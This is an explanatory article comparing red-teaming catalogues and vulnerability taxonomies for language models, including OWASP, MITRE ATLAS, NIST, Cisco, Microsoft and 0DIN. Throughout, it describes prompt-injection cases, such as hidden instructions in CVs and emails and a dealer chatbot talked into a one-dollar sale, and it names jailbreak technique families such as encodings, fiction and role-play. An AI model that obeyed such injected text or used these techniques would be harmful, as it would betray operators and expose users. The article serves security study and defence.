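# Red-teaming strategy catalogues and vulnerability taxonomies for language models

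## What is a red-teaming strategy catalogue, and where did the idea come from?

A red-teaming strategy catalogue is a maintained list of named ways to attack an AI language model. Testers use it to plan their tests or feed it to software that generates tests. A typical entry names something a hostile user might do, such as wrapping a forbidden request in a fictional story, writing it in a code, or hiding instructions in a document the model will read. A catalogue that sorts its entries into categories by a stated principle is also a taxonomy. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, and MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, maintain two of the best-known lists, and many companies and research groups have made their own.

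The format comes from computer security, where defenders have kept shared lists of flaws since 1999. It does not fit language models perfectly because of what a model receives when someone types to it.

### One stream of text

A chat model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The instructions of the company running the service, the user's questions, earlier replies, any web page the model has fetched and the model's own working notes all reach it in that one sequence. To keep these apart, developers insert role tags, which mark whose text follows. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe what each tag should convey. A user tag means that the text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs an answer. An assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output, which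 it can trust and continue. A tool tag marks outside material, such as a web page, that the model should use but never obey. Models that reason before they answer have another tag for the reasoning.

The company that builds a product on the model, called the operator, writes standing instructions called the system prompt. These come early in the sequence, and users normally do not see them. A bank might use them to keep the model to questions about banking. The naming varies somewhat. In the message format for its gpt-oss models, OpenAI puts the operator's instructions in a "developer" message and keeps the "system" message for technical settings, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date.

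Roles also differ in authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level, and the higher-level instruction takes priority when two conflict. A model that follows this ranking will sometimes decline a request, which is called a refusal. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public account of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and developers except in categories "that require refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is an answer that helps as far as it safely can.

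The model learns this ranking in training, but training does not guarantee that the model will always follow it. Most of the problems discussed below stem from this limitation.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or policy forbids. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in material the model reads. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application in their CV, and the model follows it instead of assessing the CV.

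People use the two terms loosely. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, a guide from the makers of an open-source testing tool, describes how Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar by giving it a new objective. The guide classifies this as jailbreaking, but Bakke overrode the dealer's instructions rather than a safety policy, so by the definitions above it was a direct prompt injection.

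The harm an attack could do depends on what the operator has connected to the model and what the model is used for. David C advises operators whose model can call tools to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft's AI red team note that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and that the medical use carries far more risk. A hospital that deploys a model therefore cannot rely on the developer's tests alone.

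### What red teaming adds to other tests

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, with the owner's permission. OpenAI's developer guide *Red teaming*, for example, limits the company's testing service to assets that the customer owns or has express authority to test. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* divides the work by what counts as a failure. Security red teaming looks for breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as a model leaking private records. Content-based red teaming looks for output that breaks a standard of behaviour, such as bigoted text or a promise made in the owner's name.

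Ordinary evaluators test whether a system behaves as intended, usually on a fixed set of questions, and they value repeatability. Red teamers look for failures that nobody has seen yet, and a single success is enough to interest them because it proves that the failure is possible. NVIDIA also points out that a low score on a security benchmark reveals weaknesses, but even a perfect score doesn't show that a model is secure, because its developers can patch it against the public test prompts or train on them. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already thought of, so it is of little use when a model gains a new ability.

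Practitioners disagree about how far red teaming can be a form of measurement. NVIDIA describes it as manual, artisanal work whose goal is not to quantify security. Promptfoo recommends running thousands of automated probes to quantify the risk before launch. Catalogues are most obviously useful for automated testing, since a test generator needs a list of strategies to work through. But the study behind NVIDIA's account, which drew on interviews with dozens of practitioners and emphasizes their creativity and intuition, also produced a list of 35 techniques under twelve strategies.

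Red-teaming of language models is related to the older practice of penetration testing. The *penetration testing* glossary entry from NIST, the American standards institute, collects seven definitions, and in most of them assessors try to get around a system's security features. They often look for several flaws that together give more access than any one would. A content red team, unlike a penetration tester, counts an offensive sentence as a finding even if no security feature was bypassed. Microsoft's testers sometimes play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

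### Three lists from computer security

Computer security's best-known catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, was created because organisations had different names for the same software flaw, so two teams could discuss one bug without knowing it. The list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to *What is a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposure (CVE)*, from the glossary of the security vendor XM Cyber.

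Each CVE identifier refers to one specific flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), two flaws should get separate identifiers if someone could fix either one without fixing the other. If one programming error causes trouble only when another triggers it, the two count as a single flaw. A record must name at least one affected product. It should also list the versions that contain a fix and identify the faulty components or functions in enough detail to distinguish the flaw from similar ones.

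The record must also state a type or cause, for which the rules refer to a separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). It catalogues kinds of mistake, such as storing passwords insecurely or trusting user input without checking it. The same kind of mistake can occur in thousands of products from unrelated companies. *Weaknesses*, a teaching page from the University of Bamberg, distinguishes a CVE, which identifies something broken, from a CWE, which explains why it is broken. In 2024 the list gained an entry for prompt injection. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page reproduces the entry's advice on detection, which is to try known injection techniques and adjust them to the system being tested, and this assumes that testers have a list of known techniques.

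The template for such a list is ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to exercises on a live part of MITRE's own network. One team imitated known intruders while another tried to detect them, and both needed the same words for what the intruders were doing. MITRE drew up the first version in 2013 and published it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics. In MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, such as obtaining login details. A technique is how the attacker goes about it, such as extracting credentials stored on a computer. A procedure is the specific way an attacker carried out the technique, including the tools used.

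ATT&CK classifies an intruder's actions first by their purpose and then by what they look like. Identical commands for deleting files can fall under defence evasion if the intruder wants to avoid detection, or under impact if the aim is to destroy the data. When MITRE's editors decide whether a new behaviour should be its own technique, they consider, among other things, whether defenders would need a different way to detect or stop it.

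Strom and colleagues do not present their list as a checklist, and they call coverage of every technique unrealistic. For example, intruders use a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings to find out where they are on the network. Staff use the same command to fix connections, so an alarm at every use would give analysts too many false alarms. Watching for that command would not cover the technique anyway, because an intruder can get the same information with another command. Catalogues of attacks on language models have the same problem, since a named technique can be carried out in different ways. The problem is probably worse for language models because the attacker's tool is ordinary language.

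Bullwinkel and colleagues apply this vocabulary to AI, mapping their tests where possible to ATT&CK and to ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart for AI systems. They record the weakness and the impact separately from the technique. For example, a scammer might send an email with hidden text that gets the user's AI assistant to display a malicious link when it summarises the message. The technique is the hidden instruction. The weakness is that models often struggle to tell the operator's instructions from the user's data. The impact depends on the link and could be stolen files or malicious software on the user's computer.

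### A failure without an address

That weakness is an odd thing to put in a catalogue, because nobody can say where it is. In SQL injection, by contrast, the flaw is in the code that pastes a visitor's text into a database command. A hostile visitor can type text that the database then runs. The standard fix, a parameterised query, keeps the text separate from the command, so the database never treats the text as a command.

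Prompt injection differs from SQL injection, although the two look alike and David C reports that many web security specialists take them for the same attack. A language model does not handle instructions and data separately. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. Operators can make attacks harder by marking outside material or training the model to give it less weight. David C doubts that anything will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, and would rather have operators restrict what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

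NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE identifiers exist to track discrete flaws that someone can fix, whereas a jailbroken model is usually just applying the parameters it learned in training. An identifier for one model's susceptibility to jailbreaks would describe something true of models in general and give users no fix to install. NVIDIA allows one exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training, because the problem then lies in a particular file. Flaws in the software around a model, such as unsafe file loading, still qualify for CVE identifiers. OpenAI's (2025) policy on assigning CVE identifiers similarly excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs reports of them elsewhere.

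Both companies release models, and both have some interest in keeping those models off a public list of flaws. The CVE rules forbid deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the type of technology, AI included, and they define vulnerabilities to include behaviours that let someone violate even an implicit security policy. But the rules also advise against counting the ability to get round an inherently imperfect defence, unless that defence is fundamentally ineffective. Safety training seems to be an inherently imperfect defence, so most jailbreaks probably fall outside CVE under the program's own rules, though the wording leaves room for dispute.

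A developer can still retrain the model, but retraining changes many parameters at once. Afterwards, the developer usually can't identify where the flaw was, and there is no guarantee that a reworded attack will also fail.

### Surface style and mechanism

When an entry in an attack catalogue can't be tied to a specific location in the system or a specific fix, its examples are often grouped by surface style. Surface style is what an observer can see in the input itself, including its wording, layout, markup, encoding and tone. Mechanism is the process in the model or system by which the input causes the failure.

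Suppose a bookshop and a shoe shop both use a language model to summarise customer reviews. Each receives a review with a row of dashes halfway down, and each gets a summary that leaves out everything below the dashes. At the bookshop, the website's software cuts reviews off at a row of dashes, so the model never received the second half. At the shoe shop, the model received the whole review but treated the dashes as its end and ignored the rest. A tester who sorts failures by appearance would file both under "separator lines" and report one problem. A programmer can fix the bookshop's software in a few minutes, but the same change won't help the shoe shop. Its model may well make the same mistake without any dashes, for example when a sentence in the middle of a review sounds like a goodbye.

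Testers can encode a hostile request in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that a large model may understand the encoded request and act on it, while a small one may not understand the encoding at all. A small model that fails to comply only because it cannot read the request gets the same score as a large model whose defences work.

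Ye and colleagues apply the same distinction to prompt injection. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to send a file of passwords to a stranger. A model might ignore the instruction because it identifies the page as tool output, which has no authority to give commands, or because the instruction resembles the requests for password files that were common attacks in its training data. Either way it passes the test, but a model that relies on resemblance is likely to fail when an attacker asks for something unfamiliar.

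## Do the public security frameworks sort risks, attackers' moves, weaknesses or consequences?

The frameworks sort by different things, and several mix risks, attackers' moves, weaknesses and consequences in one list. OWASP ranks risks, MITRE ATLAS arranges attackers' moves, NIST describes attackers by their goals and access, and Cisco starts with objectives and works down to methods. A team that files one attack under all four gets four records with little in common.

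Microsoft's AI red team uses its own scheme, which has separate fields for most of what the other frameworks combine or leave out. Its example of a scammer attacking an email assistant is therefore convenient to use in the rest of this section.

### The email attack in Microsoft's terms

Bullwinkel and colleagues call their scheme an ontology, meaning a list of the kinds of thing an attack involves and how they connect. The email example from the previous section illustrates most of them. The system is the assistant that summarises emails, and the actor is the scammer. The technique is a cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection, and the procedure is to send an email containing a hidden request for a malicious link. The weakness is again the model's trouble separating instructions from data, and the impact is whatever the link does to a user who clicks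 it.

Microsoft's account of the example leaves out the tactic and the mitigation. A tactic in this scheme is a stage of the attack. In a different operation, the team laid written instructions over an image to get a model to produce illegal content, and classified the prompt injection as "defense evasion". That label fits the email less well, because the scammer's main problem is getting instructions into a system they have no account on. "Initial access" may be the better choice.

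The red team only identifies risks, and Microsoft's product teams develop the fixes. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest defending against this type of attack by cleaning untrusted input before the model reads it and training models to rank instructions by their source. They expect these measures to reduce the risk but not remove it, so they advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output. If the input includes private information, developers should assume that the model will output it.

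The fields don't map one to one, because one attack can use several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and cause several impacts, and one weakness may need more than one mitigation. The actor may not be hostile. For example, the team used the same fields for a chatbot's replies to a user in distress, and for an image generator that an average user asked to draw a secretary and a boss. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the impact and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because testers who start from attack strategies are less likely to find something tied to a real-world risk. This advice goes against planning tests by working through a list of strategies.

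The weakness field is more informative for some kinds of failure than for others. In one operation, the team sent a crafted file to a video-processing service, which exposed details of the company's internal resources. That weakness is listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration as CWE-918, and the developers addressed it by updating one outdated component and isolating it from the network. In the image operation, the recorded weakness is "Insufficient VLM safety training" (a VLM is a model that takes images as well as text). The entries for an automated scam and for the distressed user have almost the same wording. These entries record little beyond the fact that the model failed. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that, for harmful content, they have little insight into why a given prompt succeeds or which other prompts would also succeed.

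### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August, a ranking for people who have to decide what to protect first. Invicti, a security vendor, lists the new order and the changes since 2025 in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The entries in the ranking are quite different kinds of thing.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
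| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | An attack |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | A consequence |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | A weakness in the system's design |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | A route by which trouble gets in |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | An attack |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | A weakness: missing limits on use |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A consequence |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | A consequence |
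| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Weaknesses in one component, the search over stored documents |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | A weakness in the software around the model |

A tester would file the email attack under Prompt Injection. Sensitive Information Disclosure might also apply if the link leads to the theft of confidential files. Improper Output Handling fits if the email program displays whatever link the model produces, and Excessive Agency fits if the assistant has permission to open links on its own. All of these labels can be correct at once. According to an SC Media summary produced with OWASP, the guidance emphasises how much AI security risks overlap.

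A record that contains only the code for Prompt Injection omits the scammer, the email and the malicious link. A prank that makes the assistant write its summaries in rhyme would get the same code. OWASP's entries include attack scenarios and advice, so a developer who looks up the code will learn a good deal about prompt injection in general, but not what happened in this case.

The scope of the list's entries also changes between editions. Prompt Injection now covers instructions hidden in images and audio, and the entry formerly called System Prompt Leakage now covers anything the operator gives the model that the user can't see, including descriptions of the tools the model can call. Improper Output Handling dropped five places even though its scope grew. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, attributes the drop to the greater urgency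 of everything above it. Each risk is ranked relative to the nine others, so an entry can fall while the danger it describes stays the same or grows.

### ATLAS and the attacker's steps

MITRE ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, a matrix with tactics as columns and techniques listed under them. Two of its tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from the security training site CyberDefenders. AI Model Access covers what the attacker can reach, from a public interface to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

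The matrix had 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 techniques including sub-techniques. EC-Council, a certification body, uses the larger figure and also lists 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. Counts from different sources are comparable only if they treat sub-techniques the same way. The matrix has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for version 5.0.0, released in autumn 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques by November of that year.

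Part of this growth comes from more people writing entries, so a larger matrix doesn't show that attackers have become more inventive at the same rate. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which sixteen companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases, so any count goes out of date quickly.

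MITRE now records how much evidence supports each technique. A technique marked "Feasible", for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. Users can filter the matrix by this field to separate attacks that have worked only in a laboratory from those with stronger evidence.

ATLAS classifies the email attack as LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), the same code Microsoft's testers used in the image operation. A full ATLAS record would list the scammer's steps in order, which would make it much better than OWASP's code for reconstructing the attack, but it has no field for why the model obeyed. One assistant might follow the hidden text because it sounds like an operator's instruction, and another because its developers forgot to mark emails as outside material. The two records would match because the attacker took the same steps, but the developers would need different fixes.

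### NIST's attackers and Cisco's objectives

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a taxonomy for machine learning in general, from image classifiers to chatbots. It sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In slides on the work, its lead author Vassilev lists four goals: making the model unavailable, making it give incorrect output, learning about its training data or parameters, and getting round restrictions its owner has placed on its use.

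The email attack targets a generative model that is already in service. The scammer controls only a message that the model will read, not the training data or the model itself, and needs to know little more than that the victim uses such an assistant. The scammer's goal is harder to classify. Incorrect output seems the closest category, since the summary contains a link that it shouldn't, but the scammer wants the victim's files or money and gets them on the victim's computer after the model has finished. The privacy goal in Vassilev's slides concerns the model's training data and parameters, so it doesn't cover the victim's files either.

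NIST's scheme is most useful for working out who can stop an attack. A company that rents a finished model can't inspect the training data for poisoned examples, so it has to rely on the developer for that, but it can decide which emails its assistant reads. A record of an email attack under this scheme would not mention hidden text, or even email. This is reasonable for a general taxonomy, but it gives a tester little idea of what to try next.

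In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) divide attacks in much finer detail, into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. They define an objective as why somebody attacks, a technique as how, and a subtechnique as a specific variant. Below these are procedures, such as particular encodings and formatting variations, which they leave out of the taxonomy because there are too many and they change too fast.

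In this framework, the email attack has the objective Goal Hijacking and the technique Indirect Prompt Injection. The subtechnique could be Instruction Manipulation or Obfuscation, because the scammer's text both gives an instruction and hides it. Two careful testers could choose different subtechniques and then report different coverage for the same test.

The levels are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. Jailbreak is one of the 19 objectives, and the only technique under it is also called Jailbreak. Few people jailbreak a model for its own sake (some hobbyists do), so this objective is really a method. Cisco describes subtechniques as "detailed implementation patterns", but 25 of the 112 are types of harmful content, such as profanity and unauthorised legal advice. These are consequences, and a model can produce several of them with no attacker present.

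Chang and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each technique to one objective is a simplification. For example, they file Detection Evasion under Supply Chain Compromise but note that it can help with nearly every other objective.

Cisco also grades rival frameworks in a table where only its own gets a "yes" in every row. ATLAS gets a "no" for systems with several agents or tools, although MITRE had announced techniques for AI agents a few months before Cisco's report came out. Cisco's complaint that ATLAS relies on attacks already documented is more convincing. Cisco also says that OWASP covers only ten prominent risks and gives too little detail on how attacks look in practice. That is true, but a list of 112 subtechniques would not show a small company where to begin.

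### Why does the incident record contain so little prompt injection?

Until 2026, OWASP's ranking depended on the judgment of practitioners. For the new edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the founder of OWASP's generative AI project, told ReversingLabs that the project then built classifiers to read them. About 86% of the incidents (6,639) had enough detail for the classifiers to sort. In the final ranking, the practitioners' vote counts for three quarters and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders kept the vote dominant because they didn't want one noisy year of data to override hundreds of practitioners.

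Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk. But it would have fallen outside the top ten if ranked on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The weights alone don't obviously explain why prompt injection stayed first. It ranked first in the vote but eleventh at best in the incidents, so the weighted average of its ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Invicti describes Sensitive Information Disclosure as the one entry where vote and data fully agree. If that means it ranked second in both, its average would be 2 and it would take first place. OWASP probably either combined something other than ranks, such as scores that reflect the size of a lead in the vote, or its editors made some allowance for prompt injection.

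OWASP attributes the gap to what it calls a defense effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes it: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this account, the count is low because companies work hard to prevent injection, and the danger is as great as the voters believe.

This may be partly right, but it is hard to test, because either a high or a low incident count could be taken as evidence that prompt injection is dangerous. To tell a well-defended risk from a small one, OWASP would need to know how many attempts companies block, or how often attackers succeed against systems with weak defences, and a count of published incidents includes neither figure.

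The other entries give this explanation little support. Companies presumably also work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, which practitioners ranked second, yet that ranking matches the incident record. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which also fits the explanation poorly. Defences outside the model could still be holding the numbers down, but that would need to be shown.

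A simpler explanation is that vulnerability databases are bad at recording prompt injection. As the previous section described, a CVE record needs an affected product, and model developers argue that a manipulated model has no discrete flaw to list. If a support chatbot obeys a hidden instruction, there may be nothing to register, and many victims will not know that it happened. When an attack does produce a record, it is often because of an ordinary software error further along, and the record describes that error.

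Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They collected 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned language-model terms. Most of the labels on these advisories are for long-familiar software weaknesses. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. CWE's entry for prompt injection is not among the ten most common labels, the tenth of which occurred only 11 times.

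Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 100 advisories, drawn from 260 for software that either builds on language models or often accompanies them. They labelled each advisory with one or more of OWASP's 2025 categories. Prompt injection applied to 18, making it the third most common category after Supply Chain (44) and Excessive Agency (20). At that rate, about 47 of the 260 would involve prompt injection, but at most 11 advisories in the whole collection can carry the CWE label for it.

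For example, one advisory for spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing, is labelled code injection. The label is correct, since the package could end up running an attacker's code. But the attack works through prompt templates and model-generated text, and Shifat and colleagues point out that the advisory format has no field for this. Someone counting labels would therefore miss the language model's role.

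OWASP's classifiers read the incidents and did not have to trust the labels, but they could find only what the writer of each report chose to mention. The counts also depend on whether an incident can have more than one category. In the GitHub sample, 37 of the 100 advisories needed more than one. If a classifier has to choose a single category, a prompt injection that ends in a data leak may be counted only as a leak, and the statistics will omit the cause.

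Classifier error could add to this. Shifat's two readers worked from a detailed guideline, and their agreement before discussion was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for this sort of task, but even careful readers disagree about some advisories, and a program trained or instructed by people will probably not do better. Leaving out the 1,075 incidents that lacked enough detail to sort probably lowers prompt injection's share further, because reports of prompt injection seem likely to be vaguer than reports of software bugs.

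The GitHub study is a limited check on OWASP. It covers only open-source packages, it found its advisories by keyword, and people labelling entries may be inclined to see prompt injection when it is on their list of categories. Unlike OWASP's collection, it contains no AI-harm incidents. Still, although prompt injection had looked rare in the same kind of source, it looked fairly common when people read the entries and could give each one several labels. Recording and labelling therefore probably explain a good part of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the defense effect or from practitioners overrating a famous attack.

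### Misinformation, the opposite case

Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Practitioners placed it near the bottom of their vote, but it ranked near the top of the incident record. OWASP uses the word for any incorrect or unsupported output credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or another AI system, whether or not anyone intended it.

OWASP takes the incidents seriously because a model's answers increasingly trigger actions. Invicti gives the example of a developer who asks an assistant to look for problems in some code, and the assistant invents a security flaw. In 2023 this mistake would probably have produced only a wrong sentence in a chat window, but in Invicti's example the assistant also files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

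Mend.io, another security vendor, suggests in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that practitioners underrated misinformation because they are used to thinking about attackers. This is plausible, since security practitioners vote for the risks their jobs cover. Mend.io also says that the most expensive failures are those that involve no attacker. OWASP's numbers can't support that claim because they count incidents and not costs, so three wasted hours and a stolen customer database would each count as one incident.

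Misinformation is also easier to count than prompt injection. It is a consequence that anyone who recognizes a false answer can report, while prompt injection is a cause that someone has to investigate to identify. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page makes an assistant give false medical advice. The patient will complain about the advice, and the incident will look like an ordinary model error unless an engineer finds the instruction in the logs. A few such cases would move both entries in the direction that OWASP observed, though nobody has shown how many there are.

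### A separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published another list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. An agent is a model that can take actions over several steps, usually by calling other software. According to Invicti, the older list covers models that serve as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that can use tools, keep memory between sessions and trigger events elsewhere. The agentic list's entries include goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning.

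Mend.io turns this into questions a company can ask about each AI product it owns. Can the product call tools or other systems? Does it remember anything between sessions? What can it change, and what depends on the thing it changes? The older list is enough for the email assistant that only writes summaries. If its owner lets it send replies and keep notes about the user, the company also needs the agentic list, because the scammer's message could make the assistant forward private mail or leave an instruction in its notes that affects every later session.

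The hidden text is the same in both versions, and the model makes the same mistake of obeying it. The owner changed how much damage that mistake can do. OWASP has therefore split its guidance by possible consequences, which fits its main recommendation to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't break anything important. An owner can take away the assistant's permission to send mail without understanding why the model follows strangers' instructions.

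Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with that recommendation. He told ReversingLabs that restricting agents also limits their ability to find and repair their own security problems. He would rather have systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. He accepts in principle that operators should plan for the model to be fooled, but he disagrees that more approval steps are the way to do it.

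The lists are already hard to keep separate. OWASP's entries on Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption both refer readers to the agentic list, and Invicti advises anyone whose product has anything to do with agents to use both lists. A company that counts its findings by list could easily count the same injection twice.

### What a mapping between frameworks keeps

Framework maintainers publish mappings, which pair the entries of one framework with related entries in another. OWASP has expanded its mappings for 2026, with a single appendix that connects its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK, CWE and OWASP's own agentic list. Earlier editions had links under each entry.

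A mapping between ATLAS and OWASP lets a security team that has tested for LLM Prompt Injection under ATLAS find the related OWASP entry, so the team doesn't have to start again when a customer asks about the OWASP list. It also lets someone who has identified a risk in OWASP look up how attackers have exploited it in ATLAS's case studies.

A mapping between frameworks can't supply information that nobody recorded. The OWASP code for the email attack doesn't identify the scammer's goal or access, so a mapping can't turn that code into a complete NIST record. It can only list the NIST categories that prompt injections sometimes belong to, and a tester has to go back to the original case to choose among them.

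The mappings are also many-to-many. When Shifat and colleagues compared their OWASP labels with the CWE labels on the same advisories, Supply Chain corresponded to a wide range of software weaknesses, while Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency both clustered around injection flaws. A reader who has only the CWE label for code injection can't tell whether an attacker manipulated the model, whether the model had too many permissions, or whether a model was involved at all. Converting an OWASP label to CWE and back could therefore produce the label for a different risk.

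Some frameworks use the same code for different entries. LLM07 meant System Prompt Leakage in OWASP's 2025 list and means Misinformation in the 2026 list, while LLM03 changed from Supply Chain to Excessive Agency. A test report that gives the code without the year will mislead anyone who looks it up in the wrong edition, so OWASP's new appendix specifies which version of each framework it refers to. In Cisco's report, technique 1.3 is Multi-Agent Prompt Injection in the main text but Goal Manipulation in the appendix.

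Testers can avoid most of this by keeping the full case, including the input, the system's permissions, the model's response and what happened afterwards, and adding framework codes later. When a framework changes, they can assign new codes from the evidence. A company that stored only the codes would have to run the test again, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

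## How do industry and independent guides group attack techniques?

Most guides group attacks by something a tester can observe or control, such as how the prompt is worded, how it enters the system or how many messages the attack takes. The guides differ in which they put first, so the same attack can be listed under persuasion in one guide and under multi-turn testing in another.

The guides go into detail that OWASP and ATLAS leave out, and a tester who has to write fifty different hostile prompts needs that detail.

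### A list made from interviews

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), the interview study behind NVIDIA's account of red teaming, produced one of the earliest lists of attack techniques. The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the people who posted most about jailbreaks online and asked each one who else to talk to. The interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

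The researchers marked more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts, including 190 about strategies and 134 about specific tools. They compared these passages, sorted them into techniques and broader strategies, and reread the material to check that the descriptions matched what the interviewees had said. The names of the techniques are mostly the interviewees' own words. The researchers came up with the names for the strategies and the five categories above them.

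Language strategies change the language of the prompt, for example by encoding it or writing it as computer code. Rhetoric covers persuasion that might work on a person. In Possible worlds, the attacker describes a setting with different ethics or physics, while Fictionalizing borrows an existing genre or character. Stratagems exploit knowledge of how models run, such as knowing that asking again can produce a different answer. The published total is 12 strategies and 35 techniques, but "stop sequences" (markers that make a model treat a piece of text as finished) appears under two strategies, so there are 34 different names.

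The list describes attacks as attackers think of them, which helps a tester who has run out of ideas, but it mixes several kinds of entry. Regenerating a response, starting a new session and changing the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) all leave the prompt unchanged, so they can't be identified from a log of prompts. The strategy called Socratic questioning includes an objective, which is to expose bias. Some techniques are simply good prompting. One interviewee recommended giving examples because it fixes most prompts that aren't working, and another wrote formally to get more accurate answers.

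Inie and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete, and they report that many of the techniques had stopped working on the most popular models by the time they published. They expect strategies to last longer than techniques. They say the categories in later taxonomies mostly overlap with their own, which they take as confirmation of their findings.

The overlap between the lists is weaker evidence than has been suggested, because lists drawn from the same pool of prompts will look alike whether or not their categories have anything to do with why the prompts work. One interviewee said the active community was about a dozen people on Twitter who constantly borrowed each other's ideas, and later researchers collected some of their examples from public jailbreak sites.

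### From a study to a bug bounty

0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Its *Jailbreak Taxonomy* is openly based on the interview study and keeps the study's five categories and twelve strategies.

The number of techniques has risen to 43, after 0DIN dropped the duplicate and added nine entries. Six of the new entries are under "Code and Encode", including hexadecimal, Morse code and a catch-all called "Other Encoding". The other three are misspellings, indirect wording and deceptive formatting. Possible Worlds and Fictionalizing gained no entries. This uneven growth probably has more to do with encodings than with attackers, since any existing code can become another entry, while a new way of telling a story is harder to name.

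The 0DIN programme tags each vulnerability it discloses with at least one combination of category, strategy and technique. According to its *Taxonomies Tab*, readers can use the tags to search across reports, compare vendors on a heatmap and see which families of techniques are becoming more or less common.

All of this depends on people applying the tags consistently, and a mistake in the published data could make that harder. Five of the twelve strategies have another strategy's description. For example, the text under "Scatter Shot" describes role-playing, and the text under "Socratic Questioning" describes regenerating a response. 0DIN shows these descriptions next to the tags in every report. The mistake looks like an easily fixed copying error, and the techniques one level down have sensible descriptions. But if anyone has chosen strategies by reading the descriptions, the trend charts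 now mix role-play with repeated sampling.

### Keeping the method apart from the motive

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, built its adversarial prompt engineering (APE) taxonomy because it thought "prompt injection" had come to mean too many things. *About the APE Taxonomy* says people use the phrase for a delivery route, a technique, a model's behaviour, an attacker's objective and an impact.

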